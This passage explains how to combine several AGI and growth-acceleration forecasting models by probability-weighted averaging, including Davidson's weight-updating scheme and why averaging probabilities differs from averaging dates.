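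World product has doubled a little more than once since 2000 without a transition, which is only a weak test of the doubling count. In Erdil's exponential version, the chance of getting through one doubling without a transition is about 93%, so the lack of one is almost no evidence against that version. It is stronger evidence against the view that every mode lasts about eight doublings, under which the next transition was already overdue.

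### Combining forecasts when the driver is unknown

Davidson's method also offers a way to use several pacing variables at once. Each model gets a weight for how plausible it seems, and the combined forecast is

P(by year t) = w1 · P1(by year t) + w2 · P2(by year t) + w3 · P3(by year t)

In the central case, Davidson used intuition to set starting weights of 30% each on calendar time, research effort and compute, and 10% on AGI being impossible. To update the weights on evidence, Davidson multiplied each one by the probability that its model gave to what actually happened, then rescaled them all to add up to 1.

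With m at 300, the calendar-year rule gave an 82% chance that nobody would build AGI by 2020. The research rule gave 63%, if the field grew by 11% a year throughout. If the two rules start with equal weights, then after no AGI by 2020 their weights become 57% and 43%. The possibility that AGI can't be built gains weight every year that nobody builds it, because it implies a 100% chance that nobody would have done so.

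Averaging the models' probabilities gives a different result from averaging their dates. For example, if we weight the three models' dates in the first row of the table equally and, for simplicity, treat each as certain, the average date is 2048. But the average probability that the acceleration has happened is one-third from 2037, two-thirds from 2041 and 100% from 2067. An acceleration is then twice as likely before 2048 as after it, and none of the three dates is 2048.

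Averaging dates also gives the slowest model far too much influence. If we use Erdil's historical median of 11 doublings instead of two, the doubling-count date moves from 2067 to 2254. This moves the average date from 2048 to 2111, but the combined probability still passes one half by 2041. And if one model gives any chance that the acceleration never comes, there is no average date, but the probabilities can still be combined.

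Real models give a range of dates, so the weights on them shift gradually as time passes without an acceleration. Suppose the compute model gives a 50% chance of an acceleration by 2037, the price model 40% and the doubling count 10%. With equal weights, the combined chance is 33%. If 2037 passes without an acceleration, the weights become 25%, 30% and 45%. The doubling count gains weight only because it gave the lowest chance of an acceleration by then.

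Equal weights can also be misleading when models share a driver. The price and compute models both depend on cheaper hardware, so giving each a third of the weight puts two-thirds of it on one trend. If hardware progress slows by half, both dates become about a decade later. It would be better to divide the weight among the drivers first, and then among the models that use each one.

Averaging the dates assumes that one of the models is right and we do not know which. We still have to judge how the causes combine. If an acceleration needs several conditions at once, such as cheap machines and a large enough economy, its date is the latest of the separate dates, which is 2067 in the first row. If any one condition is enough, its date is the earliest, 2037.

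The weights can also be revised before the acceleration occurs. A lasting slowdown in the growth of compute would test the compute model within a few years. The doubling count makes no comparable prediction before its transition, so evidence about it will accumulate much more slowly.
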